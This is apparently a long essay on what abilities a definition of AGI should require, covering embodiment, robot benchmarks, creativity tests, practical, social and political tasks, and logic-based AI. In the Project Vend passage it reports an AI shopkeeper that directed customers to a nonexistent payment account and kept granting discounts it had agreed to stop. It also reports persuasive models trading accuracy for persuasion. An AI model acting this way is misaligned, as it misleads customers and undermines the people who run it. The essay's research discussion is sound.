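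AI vision has improved a great deal since 2025, when GPT-5 scored zero for visual reasoning. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra could build three-dimensional computer models of a house, a circuit board and a car's transmission. Williams writes that this jump in spatial reasoning made people wonder whether it could control robots. GPT-6.2 Astra also made progress on a task in XDOF's test that involves finding a marker pen hidden behind another object.

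Robots also need to recognise when something has happened. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the model found the right moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee into a cup, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of just under one second. That is very good for most purposes, but a robot that stops pouring a second late could overfill a small cup.

Nearly all of these results are about sight. Checking whether milk has gone off usually takes a sense of smell, which none of these tests cover. Engineers could add a chemical sensor, but a person given only its readings as a column of numbers might not recognise sour milk either. Before counting a failure against an AI, testers would have to find out whether anyone could learn the task from those numbers.

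### Whether a system must have had a body

In his classic 1990 paper *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that an intelligent system had to be connected to the world directly, through its own sensors and motors. Many AI researchers at the time wrote programs that manipulated symbols, and relied on people to connect the symbols with the world. Brooks built robots from simple layers of behaviour, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering around, which responded to what the robot sensed without using a detailed internal map.

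Brooks also appealed to evolution. Animals that could move around and sense their surroundings well took billions of years to evolve, but language and expert knowledge appeared comparatively soon afterwards. He inferred that moving and sensing are the hard part, and that reasoning is fairly simple once an animal can do them.

This may be right about what is hard, but it doesn't show that the hard part has to come first. Engineers, unlike evolution, don't have to begin with creatures that can stay alive. Language models could write essays years before they could make a robot pick up a cup. Brooks has remained sceptical of them, and Greengard's *Can LLMs Make Robots Smarter?* quotes him as saying that language "is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way". That is hard to reconcile with the rankings of November 2026, in which language models beat the systems designed for robots.

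Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, argue that AGI cannot emerge without a body, though they allow the body to be a virtual one. They give several reasons:

- The most common reason for wanting AGI is to have general-purpose robots, and these must understand both the physical world and their own bodies.
- Even abstract planning depends on physical facts. A robot can't plan a route without considering whether the ceiling is high enough and the floor strong enough.
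- A description in words is only one interpretation of reality. "A room with toys on the floor" suggests a mess, but people disagree about what counts as messy.
- Some knowledge comes from bodily experience. If you ask why a banana is ripe enough to eat, the explanation eventually comes down to other people having eaten bananas of that colour without getting ill.

The point about robots concerns what an AGI should be able to do, not how it learns to do it. The point about planning shows that a planner needs physical knowledge, but a planner can look it up, as an engineer looks up how much weight a floor will bear. The banana example shows that somebody must have eaten bananas, but it doesn't have to be the system itself. Most people who know that death cap mushrooms are deadly have never tried one.

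The point about descriptions is stronger, because words always leave something out. But pictures and video can supply much of what's missing, and a system doesn't need a body to learn from them. Yann LeCun seems to favour something like this. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that learn "world models from sensory input", including intuitive physics from video. Tan and Jaiswal themselves note that his work on world models hardly mentions bodies.

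Learning by watching is not quite as good as learning by doing. A child who wonders whether a tower of blocks will fall can push it, while someone watching a video finds out only if the person on the screen pushes it. Learning from video is therefore probably slower, but it is still possible, because a large enough collection of videos will include many falling towers.

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that a being with no senses could still think, for instance about mathematics. Sensory grounding is the connection between thoughts and what the senses deliver, such as between the thought of a lemon and the look and taste of lemons. If Chalmers is right, a language model's lack of senses doesn't prove that it can't think. His argument concerns what is possible, so it doesn't show that any existing model does think. It is also compatible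 with the view that some thoughts, such as the thought of how a lemon tastes, are available only to those who have tasted one.

Others say bodies are important without arguing that every intelligent system must have one. In *Position*, Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl propose AI with a body as the next fundamental step towards AGI, which could be good advice even if there are other routes. Pothos and Widdows list embodiment, along with language, invention, complex inference and self-awareness, among the ingredients of humanity's most distinctive achievements, such as symphonies and complex scientific theories. But all the people behind these achievements had bodies, so their example can't show whether bodies were necessary.

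The recent robot results are more direct evidence. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are general-purpose language models that didn't grow up in a body as a child does, yet both could guide a humanoid robot around a room with five practice episodes for each task. The evidence would be weaker if their developers had trained them on a lot of robot data, and OpenAI does employ roboticists. The models also learned from text written by people with bodies. It seems that the training data must draw on somebody's bodily experience, but the system doesn't need to have had a body of its own.

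### Whether bodily tasks are the best evidence

The case for using bodily tasks as evidence starts from Moravec's paradox. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at intelligence tests and checkers but couldn't match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. Ma's *Transforming the Future of AI and Robotics with Multimodal LLMs* describes the paradox in terms of computing power, with high-level reasoning needing very little and basic sensing and movement needing a lot.

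The usual explanation is that evolution has been refining sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people find them effortless and don't notice how much processing they take. Multiplying two large numbers takes a computer only a few simple steps, but it feels much harder to people than picking up a pen because their ancestors didn't need multiplication to survive.

If this is right, people are bad at guessing which tasks are good tests for a machine. They are impressed when a program passes a law exam but not when a robot clears a table, although clearing the table may be the greater achievement. Tan and Jaiswal emphasize this point, writing that not everyone can pass the American bar exam, but billions of people manage to get around and find food and shelter every day.

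LeCun uses a similar argument against language models. In a July talk covered by French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he said that they can pass the bar exam but are "completely useless, essentially" with real signals, such as video or data from industrial sensors. In his view, this is why there are still no domestic robots and no "level-five" self-driving cars, which could drive unaided anywhere a person can. He has also compared AI unfavourably with house cats, saying at another event that "any house cat can plan very highly complex actions", according to IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he said in April 2026 that systems that can manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart".

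The description "completely useless" was out of date within a few months, since GPT-6.2 Astra now ties knots using a real robot's cameras and arms. LeCun's examples of missing abilities have held up better. A system that can't put a sock in a washing machine is not ready to work as a domestic robot.

The car is a better example than the cat. Most adults can learn to drive, so it is reasonable to expect the same of a machine that is supposed to match people. A cat can jump onto a crowded shelf without knocking anything over, which most people can't do, but it can't follow a recipe or read a map, so jumping can't be the best evidence of general intelligence. LeCun presumably means that cats and people can both predict and plan in the physical world and that machines can't. That may well be true, but it makes the cat a standard for one important ability, not for the range of abilities that general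 intelligence requires.

Passing a bodily test isn't always strong evidence of general intelligence either. The robots in the Mercedes-Benz plants may sort brackets very well but be unable to sort anything else. Robots beat the challenges in the Scientific American interview within months, largely because their developers recorded enough demonstrations. Written exams have the same weakness when a model has trained on similar questions.

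Failure can be just as hard to interpret. A robot that drops a cup may have a poor controller, a slow connection or slippery fingers. Written exams have an advantage here because a wrong answer has fewer possible causes. Before testers draw conclusions about intelligence from a physical failure, they should have a person try the same task with the same robot by remote control.

Tan and Jaiswal propose a much harder test than a fixed list of tasks. They predict that most discerning AI researchers won't be fully convinced that a system is an AGI until it has controlled a robot successfully in "live, uncontrolled interactions" for a long time. This prediction is doubtful, since Chen and colleagues were convinced without seeing a robot do anything, but the test is a good one because the real world keeps producing situations that nobody planned.

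But the test is so demanding because of its surprises, and surprises don't come only from moving around. Running a small charity's office for a year would also produce many, such as a missing invoice or a treasurer who resigns without notice, and an AI could deal with most of them from a computer. Long, unpredictable tasks are probably better evidence of general intelligence than short, predictable ones, whether or not they involve a body.

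The coffee test has some of this unpredictability, because the robot has never seen the kitchen. One of Artificial Analysis's tasks covers a small part of the test: the robot has to pour water from a kettle through a coffee dripper, getting at least 150 millilitres through and spilling no more than 5%. It doesn't have to find the coffee or work out how to turn on a stranger's coffee machine. A robot that had practised in thousands of kitchens could pass even the full test without being able to make anything but coffee. The test would measure generality better if the stranger could ask for something else, such as soup, once the robot was in the kitchen.

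## Whether artistic, practical, social and political problems are required

Success in most artistic, practical, social and political tasks depends on how people judge the result or react to it. A robot that makes soup in a stranger's kitchen succeeds only if the stranger wants to eat it. The goal is also often unsettled at the start. Someone writing a song for a friend's wedding may not know whether it should be funny or tender until she has tried both. The residents of an apartment block may have to settle whether the roof needs replacing before they can discuss who pays. Practical tasks fit this description less well, since success can be as clear as whether a car starts. But the goal can still change, as when a family whose car won't start decides to take a later flight.

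Early AI researchers expected machines to handle artistic and social tasks. In the late 1950s, Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would write music that critics accepted as having "considerable aesthetic value", according to Open Philanthropy. Minsky's list, which Darrach (1970) quoted in the magazine Life, included the ability to "play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". Minsky expected such a machine in three to eight years, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him. Simon named critics as the judges of the music, but nobody has agreed on who should judge a machine's skill at office politics.

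### Art

Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything". In 2001 Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, turned her remark into a test. They thought the Turing test encouraged programmers to trick people, and they wanted a test that a machine could pass only by originating something. A machine passes the Lovelace test if:

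1. It produces something, such as a story.
2. It did so by a process it can repeat, and not through a hardware fault.
3. Its designer, or anyone with the designer's knowledge and resources, can't explain how it did it.

The explanation in the third condition has to refer to the machine's "architecture, knowledge-base, and core functions", as *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) quotes it.

People disagree about whether this test is impossible or too easy. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, reports the objection that no machine could pass, because anyone able to build the machine could also explain its output, given enough time. If the machine had learned from data, the designer could work out what data it must have needed. *Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) argues instead that models which learn to generate text or images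 come closer to passing, because they have no expert behind them who knows how they do it.

The second view fits today's models better, because their engineers can describe the training but can rarely say why a model produced one word rather than another. However, the test measures what the designer knows, which has little to do with art. A model that kept printing the same inexplicable nonsense would pass, and a good poem would no longer count as creative if researchers found a way to trace how a model had written it.

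Riedl's replacement, Lovelace 2.0, doesn't ask for an explanation. A judge chooses a type of work and sets some conditions. In Riedl's example, the machine has to tell a story in which aliens abduct a boy who has fallen in love with a girl, and she saves the world with the help of a talking cat. A referee rules out anything an average person couldn't do. The judge then starts with one condition and adds another each round until the machine fails, and its score is the average number of rounds it passes. If it fails three judges in rounds 4, 6 and 8, it has passed 3, 5 and 7 rounds, so it scores 5. (Riedl's formula averages the rounds it failed, which gives 6.)

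Any leading language model can now write the story about the cat. That is a real achievement, since Riedl wrote in 2014 that no story generator could pass the Lovelace 2.0 test. But the test measures only whether a machine can follow complicated instructions in an artistic medium. By design, beauty is not a criterion, and the story need be no better than an unskilled person's. A songwriter could follow every instruction and still write a bad wedding song.

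Burnell and colleagues didn't make creativity a faculty, partly because of subjectivity and partly because being creative usually means producing things that are both new and good, which may simply be part of behaving intelligently. In that case, their framework already covers it. The second reason implies that a system with enough knowledge, flexibility and problem-solving ability should also be able to write well.

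*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) describes an experiment with 2024 models which suggests that the matter is more complicated. Graduates of leading American creative writing programmes wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same task, with instructions and some examples. Readers then compared a human passage with an AI passage, without knowing which was which, and chose the one closer to the author's style and the one that was better written. The readers were 28 of the trained writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 other people with college degrees. For 30 of the authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o by giving the finished model further training on the author's complete works.

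| Readers | Question | AI with instructions only | AI fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Closer in style | 29% (0.16) | 74% (8.16) |
| Trained writers | Better written | 27% (0.13) | 58% (1.87) |
| Other graduates | Closer in style | 51% (1.06) | 80% (16.65) |
| Other graduates | Better written | 57% (1.82) | 70% (5.42) |

The percentages show roughly how often readers chose the AI's passage. The odds ratios in brackets, which Chakrabarty and colleagues report, make the preferences look larger than they are. If readers choose the AI's passage 74% of the time, the odds of choosing it are 74 to 26, or about 2.8, and the odds of choosing the human passage are 26 to 74, or about 0.35. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 8, although readers chose the AI's passage less than three times as often as the human one. The percentages for AI given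 only instructions come from doing this calculation in reverse.

Trained writers clearly preferred human work at first, but they preferred the models' work after the models had a little extra training. Fine-tuning and generating text cost a median of $81 per author. Fine-tuning removed many of the clichés that had made the models' writing recognizable, and a program for detecting AI text caught 97% of the earlier passages but 3% of the new ones. GPT-4o's general abilities were presumably much the same before and after, so they were enough for it to learn to write good literary prose, but not to do so without the extra training. This would count as a success under a definition of AGI that requires a system to learn tasks, but might not under one that requires it to do them already, although most adults would also lose to graduates of a top writing programme.

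The experiment also shows how much the results depend on who judges. Trained writers' agreement about quality was moderate to good, at 0.41 before fine-tuning and 0.67 after, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The other graduates' agreement was only 0.08 and 0.12. One group rated the models given only instructions above trained writers, while the other rated them below. Without having to decide which group is right, test designers need to specify which one will judge.

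The task was also narrower than writing usually is. Everybody received a detailed description of what the passage should contain and imitated an author with an established style. Writers didn't have to decide what was worth writing about, although Chakrabarty and colleagues rightly reply that they still had to make original choices about words and voice. A 450-word passage is also too short to show whether a story holds together.

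Gajewska (2025), in *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, showed 46 Polish master's students pictures by human artists and by DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image model from 2022. In some conditions the students did no better than chance at telling them apart, and they liked both kinds about equally. However, Gajewska took the AI pictures from those OpenAI had chosen to post on social media, so people had decided which ones were good enough to show, and that decision is a large part of an artist's work.

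Gajewska also describes an earlier experiment in which people liked paintings more, and found them more beautiful and meaningful, when they believed a person had made them. If a bride loves a song partly because her oldest friend wrote it, a machine can't write one she will love in the same way. A professional songwriter can't either, so this doesn't show that either lacks ability.

### Practical problems

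According to *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024), the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield sees human flexibility in ordinary activities such as navigating the neighbourhood, bargaining at a market, raising children and managing household money. Most people can do these things, whereas intelligence tests focus on differences between people.

Some psychologists think such tasks require a separate ability. Since the 1980s Robert Sternberg has argued that practical intelligence differs from the analytical kind that IQ tests measure. He and his colleagues gave people descriptions of problems at work, asked them to rate possible responses, and compared their ratings with experts' ratings. Sternberg reported that the scores predicted success at work and were only weakly related to IQ. Howard Gardner's *Frames of Mind* (1983) went further and proposed seven separate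 intelligences, including musical, bodily and interpersonal ones. Gardner later added an eighth, for understanding nature.

Researchers who study mental tests have mostly been unconvinced. Linda Gottfredson argued in *Dissecting Practical Intelligence Theory* (2003) that Sternberg relied on a few small studies of unusual groups, while a large body of research showed that general intelligence predicts performance in all kinds of jobs. In the same year, Nathan Brody reanalysed results from one of Sternberg's tests and found that people who did well on the practical part tended to do well on the analytical and creative parts too. In *Beyond g* (2006), Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon gave 200 adults two tests for each of Gardner's eight intelligences. Scores on most of the tests, including the interpersonal ones, were closely tied to a single general factor, though the musical and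 bodily tests were among the exceptions.

These are good objections to the claim that people have several unrelated intelligences, but they don't prove that people have only one. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues explain that the statistics can show that a single underlying cause is possible, but can't rule out other explanations. For example, good schooling might improve several separate abilities at once. More importantly, GPT-5's uneven scores showed that abilities that go together in people needn't do so in a machine. Even if practical skill in people is just general intelligence applied to practical problems, testers still have to check it separately in AI.

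Describing a solution is also different from carrying it out. To test how easily a system thinks of practical solutions, *A Definition of AGI* asks it to list ways to get a reluctant child to go to school, a task that is easier than getting the child to go.

In spring 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let an AI run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month as a test. The model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system, while people from Andon Labs filled the fridge. According to Anthropic's report, *Project Vend*, the model was good at finding suppliers and refused to order harmful products. But it turned down $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and told customers to send money to an account that did not exist. The value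 of the business fell from about $1,000 to less than $800.

The model had enough business knowledge to avoid these mistakes. It could explain the right policy but couldn't stick to it when people kept asking for exceptions. When an employee asked whether it made sense to give a staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff, the model agreed that this was a good point and announced that it would stop, but within days it was offering discounts again.

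Anthropic reported on a second trial in December 2025. With newer models, better software for tracking stock and customers, and an AI manager, the shop mostly stopped losing money. One of the most useful changes was making the model follow a procedure, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Human businesses use checklists too, so it would be unfair to hold this against the AI. But the model was still gullible, and was ready to agree to a fixed price for a future delivery of onions until someone mentioned that American law has banned onion futures since 1958.

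The customers in these trials worked for an AI company and enjoyed trying to trick the shopkeeper, a problem most shops don't have. Models are also far better now than in 2025. But the trials are good evidence that a system can know how to run a shop without being able to run one, and that a written test might not reveal the difference.

### Social problems

The shop's trouble with discounts was as much social as practical, because the model had to disappoint people and tolerate their complaints. Definitions of AGI classify social skills differently. *A Definition of AGI* places them under other abilities: empathy under common sense, recognising emotions in faces under describing images, and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel) under reasoning. Burnell and colleagues treat social cognition as a separate faculty, which also includes following social norms,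 cooperating and negotiating.

Dividing social skill among other abilities makes it easier to test, because most of it can then be covered by questions with right answers. But a system could get full marks for social skill without having to do things like apologise to someone. In one question in *A Definition of AGI*, Mary picks up a can of crisps in a supermarket and walks to the till, and the system has to answer whether she is likely to know that the crisps are mouldy. The question tests theory of mind, for which GPT-5 got full marks in 2025.

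The same can of crisps appears in SimpleToM, a test by Yuling Gu and colleagues (2024) that also includes questions about what Mary will do next and whether her behaviour is reasonable. GPT-4o correctly answered about 96% of the questions about what people knew, but only about half of those about what they would do and about 15% of those about whether their behaviour was reasonable. For example, it might answer that Mary didn't know about the mould, then predict that she would report it or judge that she was wrong to buy the crisps. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did better, and today's models would probably do better still. But the result shows that a model that correctly identifies what a person believes may not use that answer to predict or judge what the person does.

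A wrong answer can also mislead us about what a model understands. *Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans* (2024), by James Strachan and colleagues, compared language models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched or beat people at understanding hints, false beliefs and misdirection, but did badly at recognising a faux pas, such as insulting a friend's curtains without knowing that she has just bought them. Further tests suggested that GPT-4 could work out what the speaker probably didn't know, but did not commit to that conclusion without proof. Such caution is a fault when dealing with people, but it is different from failing to understand them.

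Inclination and ability are even harder to separate in deception. Burnell and colleagues include deception among social skills but note that it could be harmful. A model trained never to lie may fail a test of deception that it could otherwise pass. Most people wouldn't call an honest colleague less intelligent for refusing to bluff. A fair test could ask the model to recognise a bluff, or to play a game in which everyone has agreed to allow bluffing.

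Live conversation is a better test than written questions because the other person can reply. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at once, then say which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular character, they picked it as the person 73% of the time. It did much worse without those instructions.

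This is impressive, but five minutes with a stranger leaves out most of social life. Someone who notices that a colleague is upset has to decide whether to ask about it today, next week or never, and then has to work with that colleague for years. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with poor social understanding to do badly in complex dealings with people, but admit that researchers still need to establish how scores on such faculties relate to real-world performance. Long trials could provide that evidence if the people dealing with the system judged whether things went well.

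### Political problems

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber explained why political problems are difficult in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They called problems such as crime, poverty and where to build a motorway "wicked", meaning tricky, and contrasted them with "tame" problems such as solving an equation or forcing checkmate in five moves. Wicked problems have several awkward features:

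- People can't agree on what the problem is, and each description of it suggests a different solution. If crime is due to a lack of police, the solution is to hire some, but if it is due to a lack of jobs, more police may not help much.
- Nothing shows when the problem is solved. Planners stop because they run out of time, money or patience.
- Solutions are better or worse instead of true or false, and people with different interests will judge them differently.
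- Every attempt has consequences. A city can't build a motorway to see what happens and then put everything back.

Political problems are an extreme case of ill-structured problems, in which the solver has to work out the goal, the options or the test of success along the way. Deciding whether to replace the roof on a block of flats has all of these features on a small scale. The family on the top floor has a leak, the owner of a ground-floor flat thinks a patch would do, and a retired couple can't afford a patch or a new roof.

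AI can help with part of such a problem. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator, which they described in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024). More than 5,700 people in Britain took part, in small groups that discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age. It worked like this:

1. Each member wrote down an opinion privately.
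2. The AI drafted several statements for the whole group, predicted how each member would rank them, and used the predictions to choose the best.
3. Members criticised the winning statement.
4. The AI wrote a revised version, and the members voted again.

People preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The human mediators were other participants who could earn a bonus for writing well, so this doesn't show that the AI can beat a professional. The AI also didn't check facts or keep people on topic. Most importantly, group members only had to endorse a statement, whereas the residents have to pay the bill.

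AI is also good at changing people's opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well 19 models could persuade nearly 77,000 people in Britain on 707 political issues. Models were most persuasive when they filled a conversation with facts and evidence, and special training made some of them up to 51% more persuasive. However, the methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to reduce accuracy. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) had Americans talk to a model about the 2024 presidential election. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of campaign advertisements.

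Persuasion is a limited political skill. If one model persuaded the top-floor family to insist on a new roof and another persuaded the ground-floor owner to refuse, both would have succeeded, but the residents would be further from agreement. Mediation is closer to what the residents need, but someone still has to make the decision binding. An AI can't do this because it can't vote, hold office or sign the contract with the roofers.

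An AI's lack of legal standing doesn't show a lack of ability. A 16-year-old who understands an election better than her parents still can't vote in most countries, and a foreign diplomat may negotiate well with a government she could never join. As in the remote-control test for robots, we can compare the AI with a capable person in the same position, in this case the same legal position. If that person would fail for the same reason, the AI's failure isn't evidence about its intelligence. But the AI does lack an ability if it couldn't get the residents to agree when a good adviser with no vote could have.

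Solving a problem can also require standing, the right to take part in the decision. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give the example of community groups that managed forests in India and Nepal. Women used the forests most, but many groups allowed only one member per household, usually a man, and met when women were busy at home. As a result, the groups' decisions were less fair and less efficient. A clever adviser, human or machine, could have pointed out the problem and proposed better rules, but couldn't have taken the women's place, because part of the solution was for the women themselves to have a say.

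Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reject the idea that solving a social problem means finding the best way to satisfy people's existing preferences. People often change their minds about what they want when they hear from others, and they may reject a decision made without them even if they would have chosen the same thing. An AGI can reasonably be required to understand this and to help people reach decisions together. It would make no sense to require it to make a legitimate decision on its own, because no single person can do that either.

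### Who chooses the list

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that deciding whether all these tasks belong on the list is always partly a judgement about what is valuable. They describe intelligence as a "thick" concept, a word that both describes something and praises it, as "healthy" does. Their example is Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admitted that the models were bad at arithmetic and at sticking to facts, but didn't explain why these weaknesses mattered less than strengths such as translation.

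Many definitions make a less obvious value judgement by treating intelligence as skill at achieving whatever goal one has. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that it could also include working out which goals are worth pursuing. This makes no difference in chess, where the goal is fixed, but it matters a great deal when the goal is unsettled. If residents are arguing about their building's roof, the most intelligent contribution might be to ask whether the building should be sold. People may not want machines that question their instructions, but that is a reason to limit how a machine uses this ability, and a shopkeeper or mediator without it would be much less useful.

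*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a 2025 paper by Blili-Hamelin and other researchers, takes the criticism further and recommends replacing AGI with many specific goals. It warns against "generality debt", using the word "general" to put off deciding which kinds of generality are worth having. It also objects that the people who build AI are setting the field's goals with little input from other disciplines or from the people the technology will affect. The paper grants that a better definition of AGI might help, but argues that a single goal for the whole field would still crowd out others, and that the words "intelligence" and "generality" would keep attracting hype.

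These are reasons for caution about AGI as a goal, but not strong reasons against asking what the term covers. Even when a choice involves values, some options can be better than others. Doctors can disagree about whether mild short-sightedness is a health problem while agreeing that a broken leg is one. Similarly, people can disagree about whether an AGI must write publishable novels while agreeing that a system that can't tell when it has offended someone lacks an ability most people have.

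Those who prefer short lists can also reply that artistic, practical, social and political tasks need no separate place because they reduce to general reasoning plus knowledge. Someone who knows enough about people and roofs, and reasons well enough, should be able to find a proposal the residents will accept. Burnell and colleagues' second reason for leaving out creativity is an example of this argument, and so is the way *A Definition of AGI* treats social skill. If the argument is right, adding these tasks to the list would count the same abilities twice.

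The argument may be right about what the tasks require. The shop improved with better models and procedures, without a special faculty for shopkeeping. But it doesn't follow that a test of reasoning and knowledge is enough, because a system can have the relevant knowledge and fail to use it. GPT-4o correctly identified that Mary was unaware of the mould but still misjudged her, and the shopkeeper identified its discounts as foolish but still gave them. Only tasks that need several abilities at once can show whether a system can combine them.

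It therefore seems right to require all four kinds of task at the level of an ordinary adult, but not to require legal standing. The wider participation that critics demand would help in choosing the examples. Carers and shopkeepers know which parts of their work newcomers find hardest, and researchers who have never done the work could easily leave those parts out.

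## What logic-based AI research left out

From the late 1950s, one group of AI researchers wanted to write down what people know about the world in formal logic and have a program deduce what followed. They hoped this one method would eventually cover practical and social tasks as well as mathematics. Their programs did best on formal tasks, and critics argued that the method left out much of what makes other tasks difficult.

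### From stacking blocks to tidying a kitchen

A formal task has three parts that somebody has specified exactly in advance. A standard example is a puzzle with three toy blocks, A, B and C:

- **Starting point:** C is on A, and both A and B are on the table.
- **Permitted steps:** Take a block that has nothing on top of it, and put it on the table or on another block that has nothing on top of it.
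- **Test of success:** A is on B, and B is on C.

The solution is to put C on the table, then B on C, then A on B. A program can find it by trying everything, because three blocks have only 13 possible arrangements: one with every block on the table, six with one block on another and the third by itself, and six with all three in a stack. But formal tasks aren't always easy. Ten blocks have almost 59 million arrangements, and chess has far more positions than any computer could check.

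Now suppose the task is to tidy a kitchen that four people share. Much of what the puzzle provided is missing:

- **Which objects matter.** The dirty pans do, and the dust behind the fridge probably doesn't. A jar of cloudy water with a twig in it could be rubbish or somebody's attempt to grow a plant.
- **What counts as tidy.** One person wants the worktops empty, and another wants the spices next to the stove.
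- **Who may object.** Throwing away old cheese is fine if it's yours, but if it's a flatmate's, you should probably ask.
- **What can be seen.** The puzzle comes with a complete list of where everything is. In the kitchen you have to look, and you can't tell whether there is soup in a pot until you lift the lid.

Someone could make this a formal task by listing every object and its proper place, but whoever wrote the list would do most of the thinking, including deciding where the jar and the cheese belong.

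### The case for writing everything down

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, proposed the logical method in 1958 in "Programs with Common Sense". He described an "advice taker", a program that would store facts as sentences and deduce from them what to do. In his example, someone is sitting at a desk at home and wants to get to the airport. The program stores the facts that the car is at home, that the airport is in the same county, that people can walk around a home and that they can drive around a county. It should deduce that the person needs to walk to the car.

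This method was attractive because it was general. A program might only be able to plan trips to the airport, but the sentence "The car is at home" is useful for planning that trip, washing the car, or finding an umbrella left in it. Nilsson (1987), in *Logic and Artificial Intelligence*, a draft of an article he published in 1991, adds that sentences are easier to change than programs and help machines communicate with people.

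Nilsson illustrates the reasoning with a robot that paints green any object listed as a box in its memory. Its memory contains the sentences "All blue things are boxes" and "G17 is blue", but not "G17 is a box", so the robot doesn't paint G17 until it deduces the missing sentence. Deduction is safe in the sense that a sentence deduced from true sentences must also be true.

Patrick Hayes's "Naive Physics Manifesto" of 1978 proposed a formal theory of what ordinary people know about everyday physics, such as liquids, shapes and what holds objects up. The theory "should cover the whole range of everyday physical phenomena" (quoted in Davis, 1998, *The Naive Physics Perplex*). Members of a committee would each write one part and meet from time to time to fit the parts together. Hayes wanted to put off writing programs until the theory was largely complete, because people too easily assume that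 the knowledge in a working program must be right.

These researchers thought a machine needed more than deduction. Nilsson expected successful systems to combine several techniques, and called his own view "still just a thesis". He claimed that people could probably write down the knowledge an intelligent machine needs. He saw the alternative as building a separate program for every kind of task, and wrote that "there are too many niches" for that. His argument deserves serious attention from anyone who wants an AI with a wide range of abilities.

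### Turning sensations into symbols

The box-painting robot starts with the sentence "G17 is blue", but a camera produces millions of numbers that record the brightness of tiny dots, and something has to turn these into a list of objects and colours. Nilsson's framework includes a function for this step, called *see*, but he admits that researchers had done very little work on connecting reasoning to the world.

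It's also unclear what makes a symbol mean anything to the machine. Nilsson points out that words like "Box" and "Green" help only the programmer, since the program would run just as well with "G011" and "G023". He answers that each sentence rules out some ways the world could be, and the designer keeps adding sentences until the remaining possibilities are close enough for the machine's purposes.

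Stevan Harnad argued in "The Symbol Grounding Problem" (1990) that symbols can't get their meaning only from other symbols. He compared this to trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese dictionary, in which every definition leads to more Chinese. Some symbols have to be connected to what the senses detect. Brooks's robots avoided the problem by doing without such symbols.

### The frame problem

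McCarthy and Hayes described the frame problem in a 1969 paper, "Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence". They tried to prove that one person could start a conversation with another by looking up their number and phoning them. To complete the proof, they had to add the assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

To see why, suppose a program knows three things:

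1. The mug is on the table.
2. The mug is blue.
3. If you move an object to the shelf, it will be on the shelf.

Suppose someone moves a blue mug to a shelf. A logic-based program can deduce that the mug is now on the shelf, but not that it's still blue, because none of the sentences it has been given rules out that moving a mug changes its colour. It needs another sentence to say that moving an object doesn't change its colour, and others to say that moving a mug doesn't empty the fridge or turn on the oven. With *m* actions and *n* facts that could change, it may need as many as *m* × *n* of these sentences. A kitchen with 50 actions and 200 facts could need 10,000, nearly all of them stating that a particular action leaves a particular fact unchanged.

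Nilsson and Richard Fikes used a simple remedy in STRIPS, a planning program from 1971. They listed only what each action changes, and the program treated everything else as unchanged. This works for the block puzzle, but if someone moves a tray of mugs and the list mentions only the tray, the program will still record the mugs in their old place. In *Rigor mortis*, a reply to Nilsson, Birnbaum (1991) notes that the remedy suits only simple domains, such as those where an action always has the same results. He also finds STRIPS a strange example for Nilsson to use in a defence of logic, since the program doesn't deduce which facts stay the same but just leaves them in its description of the world.

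Other researchers tried to put the assumption into the logic itself, as a rule that as little as possible changes. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott found a case where this fails. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at Fred. We expect Fred to die, but the rule also allows a story in which the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred survives, because each story contains one change that the other doesn't.

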